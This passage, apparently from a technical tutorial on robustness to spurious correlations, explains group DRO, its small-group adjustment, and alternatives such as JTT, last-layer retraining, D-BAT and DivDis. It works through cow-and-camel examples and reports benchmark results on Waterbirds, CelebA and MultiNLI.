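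Zhai and colleagues prove that in some models the weights have no such influence. One example is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, linearly independent inputs and a squared loss. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting changes the multiples, but only one combination of the inputs fits all the labels exactly. Any reweighting scheme that reaches zero loss must therefore end at the same parameters as ERM from the same starting point. In a test on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

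The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks, provided that training runs indefinitely with a small learning rate and the weights settle at positive values. A pretrained ResNet-50 that trains for 300 epochs (passes through the data) does not meet those conditions, so the theorem doesn't contradict the Waterbirds gain, but it does show that such a gain can't be relied on.

### Preventing a perfect fit

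Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to keep the network from fitting every training example, which restores the trade-off between groups. The first was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. They raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping. They trained for one epoch instead of 300 or 50 on the image datasets, and for three instead of 20 on MultiNLI.

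| Setting | Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
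| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The training accuracies show why this works. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network got only 35.7% of its worst group's training examples right, while the group DRO network got 97.5%. Neither could memorise everything, so ERM gave up the rare group to keep its average high and group DRO did not. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of what group DRO gained in training carried over to new photographs. (On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, and only early stopping did.)

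The gaps in the lower rows somewhat overstate group DRO's advantage, because the same restrictions made ERM worse. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% without the penalty and 21.3% with it. It would be fairer to compare the methods after tuning each one separately, and Sagawa and colleagues also did this, after one further change to group DRO.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that a mild penalty is not enough for the group weights to matter. For very wide networks with a squared loss, if the penalised model's training loss still falls below a small $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The penalty therefore has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

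### Allowing for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Low training loss on a small group is weaker evidence of low test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \Big\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\},$$

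where $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss on group $g$ and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,600 gets 0.03. The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient of its own. It changes which group counts as the worst, and training then pushes the small groups' losses lower than the others'. Adding the same terms to an ERM average would only add a constant.

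With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was about one point. $C$ needs careful tuning, since $C = 4$ overcompensated on Waterbirds and reduced accuracy on the larger groups. The adjustment can't supply information that a small group lacks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which later re-tested the method, suggests that a handful of examples may represent their group too poorly for any training method to generalise from them.

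### Could fixed weights do the same job?

In the worked example, weighting the groups equally is enough to pick the animal rule, because its average loss is 0.3 and the background rule's is 1.05. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with this simpler method, called upweighting, which samples every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method, and also tuned the adjustment for group DRO.

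| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balancing the groups accounts for 24 of the 28 points of improvement on Waterbirds and about 36 of the 41 on CelebA, the two image datasets. MultiNLI provides stronger evidence for group DRO, because equal weights did worse than ERM there, seemingly by overemphasising a rare group at the expense of others. Group DRO's average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

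These scores also depended on group labels in the validation data, because the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on that data. For Waterbirds, they had built a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

When the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always reproduces the group DRO solution. For other losses, Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, doubt that this matters much in practice. They prove that, under mild conditions, a group DRO solution is still a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the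 average loss on some mixture of the groups. That point may be a local maximum, but then an algorithm that takes weighted gradient steps will not settle there either. If they are right, running group DRO is much like running ERM on a well-chosen mixture, and the benefit lies in finding the mixture. The MultiNLI results suggest that a guessed mixture can perform badly.

### Groups that are hard for other reasons

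A group can have a high loss for reasons other than a spurious cue. Suppose the worked example also has a third group, made up of badly blurred photographs, on which the background rule has a loss of 2.4 and the animal rule 2.5. The blurred photographs are now the worst group under either rule, so group DRO switches back to the background rule. This lowers the loss on the blurred photographs by only 0.1 and leaves a loss of 2.0 on the cows on sand.

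Słowik and Bottou illustrate this problem with images from bad cameras. They propose subtracting a calibration constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum. (The $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ adjustment has the same form with the sign reversed.) One possible reference for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained on that group alone. If the two rules were the only ones available, the constants would be 0.1 for the majority, 0.3 for the minority and 2.4 for the blurred group. The background rule's largest excess loss is then 1.7 and the animal rule's is 0.2, so group DRO again selects the animal rule. Choosing the constants means deciding which differences in performance are acceptable, and Słowik and Bottou stress that this choice is not a mathematical one. They also advise against using the method if the best achievable loss on some group is unacceptable,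 since no group DRO solution can improve on it.

Individual bad examples cause a similar problem. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that one existing remedy discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. This is risky when the cue is spurious, because the remedy could also discard correctly labelled examples that contradict the cue. For instance, a model that relies on the background has a very high loss on a correctly labelled cow on sand. The paper also mentions uses of group DRO beyond image classifiers, including choosing the mixture of pre-training data and aligning models with the preferences of different groups of people.

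Group DRO can help even when the developer identifies the spurious cue imperfectly. In a supplementary CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups using lipstick instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to gender, so the new groups still separated most of the examples that mattered.

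### When the minority group is empty

Without the minority, the worked example has only the majority group, where the background rule has a loss of 0.1 and the animal rule has a loss of 0.3. The majority is therefore the worst group under both rules, and group DRO picks the background rule, as ERM does.

Group DRO cannot learn from a group with no training examples, even if the developer knows that the group exists. A developer may know that cows sometimes stand on sand, but without a photograph of one, there is no loss from which to compute a group weight or a gradient. The adjustment for small groups grows without limit as $n_g$ falls to zero, but it grows by the same amount for every model, so it gives no reason to prefer the animal rule. Splitting the majority into cows on grass and camels on sand does not help either, because the background predicts the label perfectly in every mixture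 of those two groups.

Lee and colleagues trained group DRO on stacked MNIST-CIFAR images in which the digit and the photograph were completely correlated. When the two varied independently in testing, it did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also deleted the minority groups from Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. ERM, group DRO and a third method for spurious correlations all did poorly, and in some settings they did worse than random guessing on the worst group. Lee and colleagues had expected this because none of the three was designed for a complete correlation or used data from the target distribution.

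They trace the failure to methods that consider only one solution. Group DRO considers several possible test distributions during training, but it produces only one classifier. Its weights reflect where the current model has been doing badly, so a weight of 0.87 on the minority is not a probability that the animal rule is right. If the final classifier goes by the background, the developer has no other classifier to switch to.

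## How well does group DRO hold up in later tests and without group labels?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues had these labels for Waterbirds because they pasted in the backgrounds themselves. For an ordinary photo collection, someone would first have to identify the spurious cue and then record it for each image. Many later researchers have tried to use fewer labels, and some have asked whether the worst-group objective is needed at all.

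### Guessing the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses an ordinary network's mistakes as a rough guide to the minority groups:

1. Train a network by ERM for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network, counting each of those examples several times.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cow and camel photographs have swapped backgrounds. A network that classifies by background misclassifies exactly those 50. If the second round counts each of them 20 times, they carry slightly more weight than the other 950 together. With the losses used earlier (0.1 and 2.0 for the background rule, 0.3 for the animal rule), the background rule's average loss rises from 0.195 to about 1.07, so ordinary training now favors the animal rule.

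The length of the first round matters a lot, because a network trained for too long memorises all 50 exceptions and makes no mistakes to collect, while too short a round fills the list with photographs that are merely difficult.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. One has a loss that gives extra weight to examples it already classifies confidently, which pushes it further towards the easy cue. The other network weights each example by

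$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the deliberately biased network and $\ell_D$ is its own. For a cow on grass, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the weight is 0.25. For a cow on sand, with losses of 2.0 and 0.3, it is 0.87.

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) point out in *Invariance Pair Guidance* that both methods need exceptions to the spurious correlation in the training set. If the correlation is complete, the biased network has no exceptions to get wrong, so these methods don't extend group DRO to that case.

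Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the worst-group objective but replace the group labels with probabilities. They train a classifier to recognise the spurious cue from a small set of examples with group labels, then run it on the whole training set. If $q_g(x_i)$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, training minimises

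$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_g(x_i)\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i q_g(x_i).$$

A landbird on a lake shore might count as 60% over water and 40% over land, and its loss would contribute to both groups in those proportions. If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary group DRO with the adjustment for small groups.

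| Method | Data with group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| LfF | validation | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Probabilistic groups | validation | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Ghosal and Li took the LfF and JTT figures from an earlier paper. Their own method beat group DRO by no more than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that estimated groups did about as well as the true ones.

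### Why tuning still needs group labels

Every method in that table except ERM uses group labels on the validation data. A developer using JTT has to choose when to stop the first round of training and how heavily to weight the mistakes from that round. Average accuracy is a poor basis for that choice because ERM has the highest average accuracy in the comparison, so maximising it would tend to favour settings that make JTT behave like ERM. Developers usually choose by worst-group accuracy instead, which requires group labels.

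Ghosal and Li also report results with group labels for only 5% of the validation examples. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls from 86.7% to 76.0%, while the probabilistic method's falls from 91.0% to 89.2%. JTT's accuracy doesn't fall on CelebA (82.2%), probably because 5% of that validation set is still 988 images. The methods save a lot of labelling, but somebody still has to identify the cue before tuning starts.

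### Balancing the groups

A developer with group labels could simply balance the groups. One way to do this is to discard majority examples until all groups are the same size, but that would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested giving small groups larger fixed weights, which keeps every example. They also proposed their own method, common gradient descent.

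| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO | Common gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0% | 7.2% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Waterbirds | 61.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | 45.2% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| MultiNLI | 69.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

Fixed weights come within about two points of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, but do worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues had found much the same. Group DRO's advantage is clearest on MultiNLI and on coloured MNIST, where the largest group is 1,000 times the size of the smallest. However, its coloured MNIST score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

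Common gradient descent changes how the algorithm picks a group. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on group $i$. A small gradient descent step on group $j$'s loss lowers the loss on group $i$ by an amount roughly proportional to $g_i \cdot g_j$. The method therefore favours the group $j$ with the largest $\sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$, because training on it most reduces the total loss across all groups.

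Common gradient descent helps when a group has a high loss because its labels are wrong. Piratla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The classifier couldn't memorise the wrong labels, so that group's loss stayed high and group DRO ended up training on it alone. Group DRO's worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for common gradient descent. In a version with MNIST digits and a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for common gradient descent.

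### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, takes a network already trained with ERM and retrains only its last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. Delzer and Bender, who re-tested it in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that the method assumes the network has learned the useful feature as well as the spurious one, but that its last layer gives the spurious one too much weight.

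Suppose a network's second-to-last layer outputs a background score $b$ and an animal score $a$, each $+1$ if it indicates a cow and $-1$ if it indicates a camel, and the last layer computes $3b + a$. A cow on sand gets $-3 + 1 = -2$, so the network classifies it as a camel. In a balanced set the background doesn't predict the label, so retraining the last layer should shrink the weight on $b$ and raise the weight on $a$, without the network having to learn anything new about cows.

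Delzer and Bender report that Kirichenko and colleagues matched the best existing methods, including group DRO, by retraining the last layer on a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report more mixed results in a later comparison, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, against 90.6% for group DRO and 62.6% for ERM, and its average accuracy was higher than group DRO's (97.0% against 92.7%). These results are good evidence that the ERM network's features already distinguished the birds. But retraining trailed group DRO on CelebA (80.7% against 89.3%) and coloured MNIST (59.8% against 73.1%), where the existing features were apparently not enough.

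Some of the success on Waterbirds may come from pretraining, since networks for this benchmark usually start from weights learned on ImageNet, which has many photographs of birds. Reweighting features in the last layer also cannot help if the earlier layers have discarded the useful feature, as appears to have happened in the networks Shah and colleagues trained on stacked images.

### Group DRO on a wider range of data

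Piratla and colleagues also ran group DRO on four datasets from WILDS, a collection with real-world distribution shifts. It clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%. It scored below ERM in all four evaluations on the other three datasets, but most of those gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so I would be wary of calling it worse on them.

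The way each dataset defines its groups may explain the difference. In CivilComments, as in Waterbirds, a group combines a label with a cue. The other three datasets group examples only by source, such as hospital or region. The worst group is then the hardest source, and upweighting it doesn't single out the examples on which a shortcut fails.

### A re-test with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested the methods on much smaller datasets. Most experiments used 1,000 images, 200 of them for validation. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, it matched the label in 98% of the images in one class and was uninformative in the other. A minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images.

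The five tasks, with their spurious cues in parentheses, were to predict the brightness of a small square (background brightness), whether a person was smiling (watermark opacity), whether a person had blond hair (gender), whether Camelyon17 tissue samples contained cancer (the hospital's colour tint) and the maturity of ovarian follicles (follicle size). The follicle dataset had 1,507 images and kept its natural proportions. Each method had to repair the same biased ERM network.

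Two of the methods in the table below use explanations of the network's predictions. RR-ClArC finds a direction in a hidden layer that represents the cue and penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

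| Worst-group accuracy | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
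| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Delzer and Bender rank the methods by the average of the four group accuracies. On that measure, CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers could not explain why.

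The ranking calls for some caution, partly because both researchers have also published work on CFKD. CFKD's teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. Each dataset had only one starting network, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gap between methods is due to chance.

The set-up also put the two older methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO, at a disadvantage. Seven of the nine starting networks already classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse 32 training images on most datasets, and the loss on these was often too low to change anything. Low training loss was also an obstacle for group DRO, as the theorem of Zhai and colleagues would suggest. Delzer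 and Bender used a strong penalty on large weights, and group DRO did improve performance on the worst group in eight of the nine datasets, although it often needed several hundred epochs.

Two validation images per group are also too few for reliable tuning. A model that is right on 30% of a group has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly. Among 50 such models, a developer should expect four or five to score 100% on that group's validation images by chance. Delzer and Bender think group DRO gave fairly consistent results partly because it had few settings to search over.

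### Finding the groups from heatmaps

The group DRO results in that table used the true group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a heatmap showing which pixels influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut.

This worked almost perfectly for the squares. On the symmetric smiling dataset, only six of the 30 images it put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there. On the blond-hair datasets, it produced no usable labels. Mistakes like these can make group DRO perform worse than no correction. On asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy was 38.6% for group DRO with the recovered labels, 42.1% with no correction, and 75.6% for group DRO with the true labels.

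### When a group itself changes

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions but assumes that each group has the same distribution in use as in training. Jo and colleagues relax this assumption with an uncertainty set that contains every mixture $\sum_g \beta_g Q_g$ in which each $Q_g$ lies within a distance $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ of the training distribution of group $g$. The allowed distance is therefore about eight times as large for a group of 56 examples as for a group of 3,600.

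The algorithm measures distance in the network's last hidden layer. At each step, it moves an example's representation a short way in the direction that raises the example's loss, pulls the representation back if it has gone beyond the allowed distance, and then updates the group weights and the model as group DRO does.

To test this, they changed which examples appear in the minority group. In one version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and those in the test set always do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the ordinary dataset to 59.8% on this version. Their method's fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%, and last-layer retraining's fell from 80.7% to 50.3%.

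On Waterbirds, group DRO surprisingly did better when the training minority contained only waterfowl and the test minority only seabirds. It scored 91.7%, compared with 90.6% on the original data. Jo and colleagues trace this to three species that the benchmark wrongly labels as waterbirds. Correcting the labels raised group DRO's score on the original data to 94.1%. This 3.5-point gain is larger than the gap between many of the competing methods on this benchmark.

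### More than one shortcut

The glasses experiment may have created a new shortcut. If the other groups kept their glasses, every man with glasses in the training set had dark hair, so a model could use glasses to predict dark hair in men. The groups were defined only by hair colour and gender, so group DRO would not have discouraged the model from using this cue.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose the photographs in the cow and camel example also carry a watermark that matches the label 90% of the time, whatever the background. A rule based on the watermark has a loss of 0.05 when the watermark matches the label and 2.0 when it doesn't, for an average of about 0.245.

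| Rule | Average (ERM) | Worst group, by background | Worst group, by background and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.195 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Watermark | 0.245 | 0.245 | 2.0 |
| Animal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A model trained with ERM learns the background rule. With groups based on the background, group DRO learns the watermark rule instead. It learns the animal rule only when the groups record both the background and the watermark.

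Recording every cue soon becomes impractical, because each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups and the smallest groups shrink quickly. If 5% of the photographs have a misleading background and 10% have a misleading watermark, only 0.5% have both. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that is about 24 images, or 12 in each of two classes.

The developer also has to know that the second cue exists. When Delzer and Bender searched for the hospital tint in Camelyon17, their heatmap clusters revealed a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to appear in only one class. In the blond-hair data, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. They had no labels for either cue, so they couldn't measure how much the cues affected the networks.

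### Group DRO for language models

The language tasks in these comparisons mostly involve classification with small models. Piratla and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for both MultiNLI and CivilComments. The groups in both datasets combine the label with a cue, so the gains of 7.6 and 14 points over ERM measure reduced reliance on that cue.

In the uses for larger models mentioned earlier, pre-training mixtures and preference alignment, a group is a domain, such as legal text, or a population of users. A lower loss on the worst domain shows that the model performs more evenly, which may be all the developer wants, but it is weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts. If negation words hint at the right answer equally often in every domain, no reweighting of the domains will discourage the model from using them, as with the watermark in the example above. To detect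 that shortcut, an evaluator would have to separately score the examples in which the negation word points to the wrong answer, as the MultiNLI groups allow.

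## How can models be trained to disagree where the training data do not decide?

When every cow in the training set stands on grass, group DRO has no counterexample to upweight, and the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same rule based on the background. Three methods from 2021 to 2023 train several models, together or in sequence, and penalize them for resembling one another. Each model must still fit the training labels, so the penalty should make the models differ only where those labels do not determine the prediction. The methods measure resemblance in different ways, and two of them need extra unlabelled images.

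### Penalising aligned gradients

The earliest of the three uses nothing beyond the ordinary training set. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, start with a shared network $f$ that turns each image into a list of features $h$. Several small classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ then predict the label from $h$. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ records how much the top score of classifier $i$ would change if each feature changed slightly, which indicates the features it relies on. The similarity of two classifiers at $h$ is the dot product of their gradients:

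$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss $\mathcal{R}$ of every classifier plus the similarity of every pair at every training example $k$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i \circ f) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k).$$

Suppose $h$ contains only a background score $b$ and an animal score $a$, each $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. A classifier that outputs $b$ has the gradient $(1, 0)$, and one that outputs $a$ has the gradient $(0, 1)$. Two background classifiers have a similarity of 1, while a background classifier and an animal classifier have a similarity of 0.

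A first-order approximation shows why different gradients lead to different predictions on new images. Near a training example with features $h^{\text{tr}}$,

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i(h^{\text{tr}}).$$

The training labels determine the first term for every classifier, and the penalty makes the second term differ between classifiers. Moving the cow from grass to sand lowers $b$ by 2 and leaves $a$ unchanged, so the background classifier's score falls from 1 to $-1$ while the animal classifier's score stays at 1.

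Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a colour photograph (CIFAR-10). In the training data, any one of the four images is enough to predict which of two classes the collage belongs to. In each of the four test sets, only one image predicts the class and the other three are randomised. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection.

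| Collection | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models from different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit alone. Dropout and three other standard penalties hardly changed this. With the gradient penalty, each of the other blocks was used by some of the models, and a typical model did well on only one of the four test sets.

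The gains on photographs were smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset, each activity appears in a typical place in training and in other places in testing. For example, the training photographs of climbing show rock and the test photographs show ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but an existing penalty on large output scores reached 67.0%. On a benchmark that tests object recognition in an unfamiliar visual style, the best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its test accuracy. They did this for the ordinary collections too, so the comparison is fair, but a developer without labelled test data could not rely on picking a model that scores as well.

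*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. First, models can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information. For example, if one classifier relied on the greenness of the background and another on the texture of the grass, their gradients would be perpendicular, but both would misclassify a cow on sand. In tests with only two classifiers, Pagliardini and colleagues could not get the gradient penalty to recover two separate features without losing accuracy, though they acknowledge that it might need more classifiers. Second, a fixed, pretrained feature extractor may already have discarded the information about the animal, in which case no classifier that uses its features can recover it.

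### Contradicting the first model

Pagliardini and colleagues compare predictions instead of gradients. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), first trains a model $h_1$ in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model $h_2$ to fit the same labels and to contradict $h_1$ on a separate set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the second model minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde x} A_{\tilde x}(h_1, h_2)\Big), \qquad A_{\tilde x} = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

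Here $x$ is a training image, $\tilde x$ is an unlabelled image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two models assign probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to "cow" for $\tilde x$. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different answers if each picked its answer at random with those probabilities.

If both models give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the chance that labels drawn from them differ is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that chance, is about 1.71. If the first model gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.20. If the second gives 0.5 instead, the penalty is 0.69. The penalty is therefore lowest when the second model confidently predicts the opposite label.

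The justification for this objective is a worst-case argument. Let $\mathcal{L}_U(h, h')$ measure how much two rules differ on the unseen distribution $U$. The developer would like to know $\mathcal{L}_U(h_1, h_U)$, the loss of $h_1$ against the true labels $h_U$, but has no labels from $U$. Let $\mathcal{H}^*$ be the set of rules that are optimal on the training distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one of these rules, $h^*$, is also optimal on $U$. Comparing $h_1$ with $h^*$ then gives the same loss as comparing it with the true labels, so

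$$\mathcal{L}_U(h_1, h_U) = \mathcal{L}_U(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}^*} \mathcal{L}_U(h_1, h_2).$$

The right-hand side needs no labels from $U$. The rule that attains the maximum fits the training data and differs from $h_1$ as much as possible on the unseen images. D-BAT looks for this rule by replacing the strict condition $h_2 \in \mathcal{H}^*$ with the training loss and minimising agreement instead of maximising difference.

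Suppose $h_1$ is the background rule and $U$ contains equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. A rule that must also classify new cows on grass and camels on sand correctly can contradict $h_1$ only on the other half of the images. The animal rule contradicts $h_1$ on all of that half, so the bound is 50%, which is also the background rule's true error rate.

The strong assumption about $h^*$ can fail when the training data contain a cue like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs, because the intended rule may then not be the most accurate one in training.

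Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple case with two binary features. Both features match the label in training, the first model uses one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only the combinations in which they conflict, so the second model must use the other feature. With real photographs, the second model can disagree in more ways. If the unlabelled photographs are all darker than the training photographs, for instance, it could classify bright photographs by their background and reverse its answer for dark ones. It would then fit every training label and contradict the first model on every unlabelled image without learning anything about animals.

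According to the paper, D-BAT's main limitation is that it fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another feature. Large networks find such shortcuts more easily and needed a weaker penalty, with $\alpha$ ranging from 1 down to 0.000001 across the experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues recommend training the models one after another because training them together was less stable and could miss the simplest rule, which may be the right one.

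### Making predictions independent

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, uses one network with several output heads. All the heads learn the training labels, and a penalty makes their predictions on unlabelled target images close to statistically independent. For the predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ of two heads, the penalty is their mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

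$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{u,v} p(\hat y_i = u, \hat y_j = v)\,\ln \frac{p(\hat y_i = u, \hat y_j = v)}{p(\hat y_i = u)\,p(\hat y_j = v)}.$$

Four target images are enough to show how this differs from D-BAT's penalty.

| Target image | Animal head | Background head | Reversed background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow |
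| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |

The animal and background heads produce each of the four possible pairs of answers once. Each pair has probability $1/4$, which equals $1/2 \times 1/2$, so each logarithm is $\ln 1 = 0$ and the mutual information is 0. Two identical background heads produce only two pairs, "cow, cow" and "camel, camel", each with probability $1/2$. Their mutual information is $2 \times \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The background head and its reversal also produce only two pairs, so their mutual information is also $\ln 2$. In both cases, one head's answer determines the other's.

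| Pair of heads | Images with different answers | Mutual information | Average D-BAT penalty, if each head gives its answer 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical heads | 0 of 4 | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| Animal and background | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Background and its reversal | 4 of 4 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

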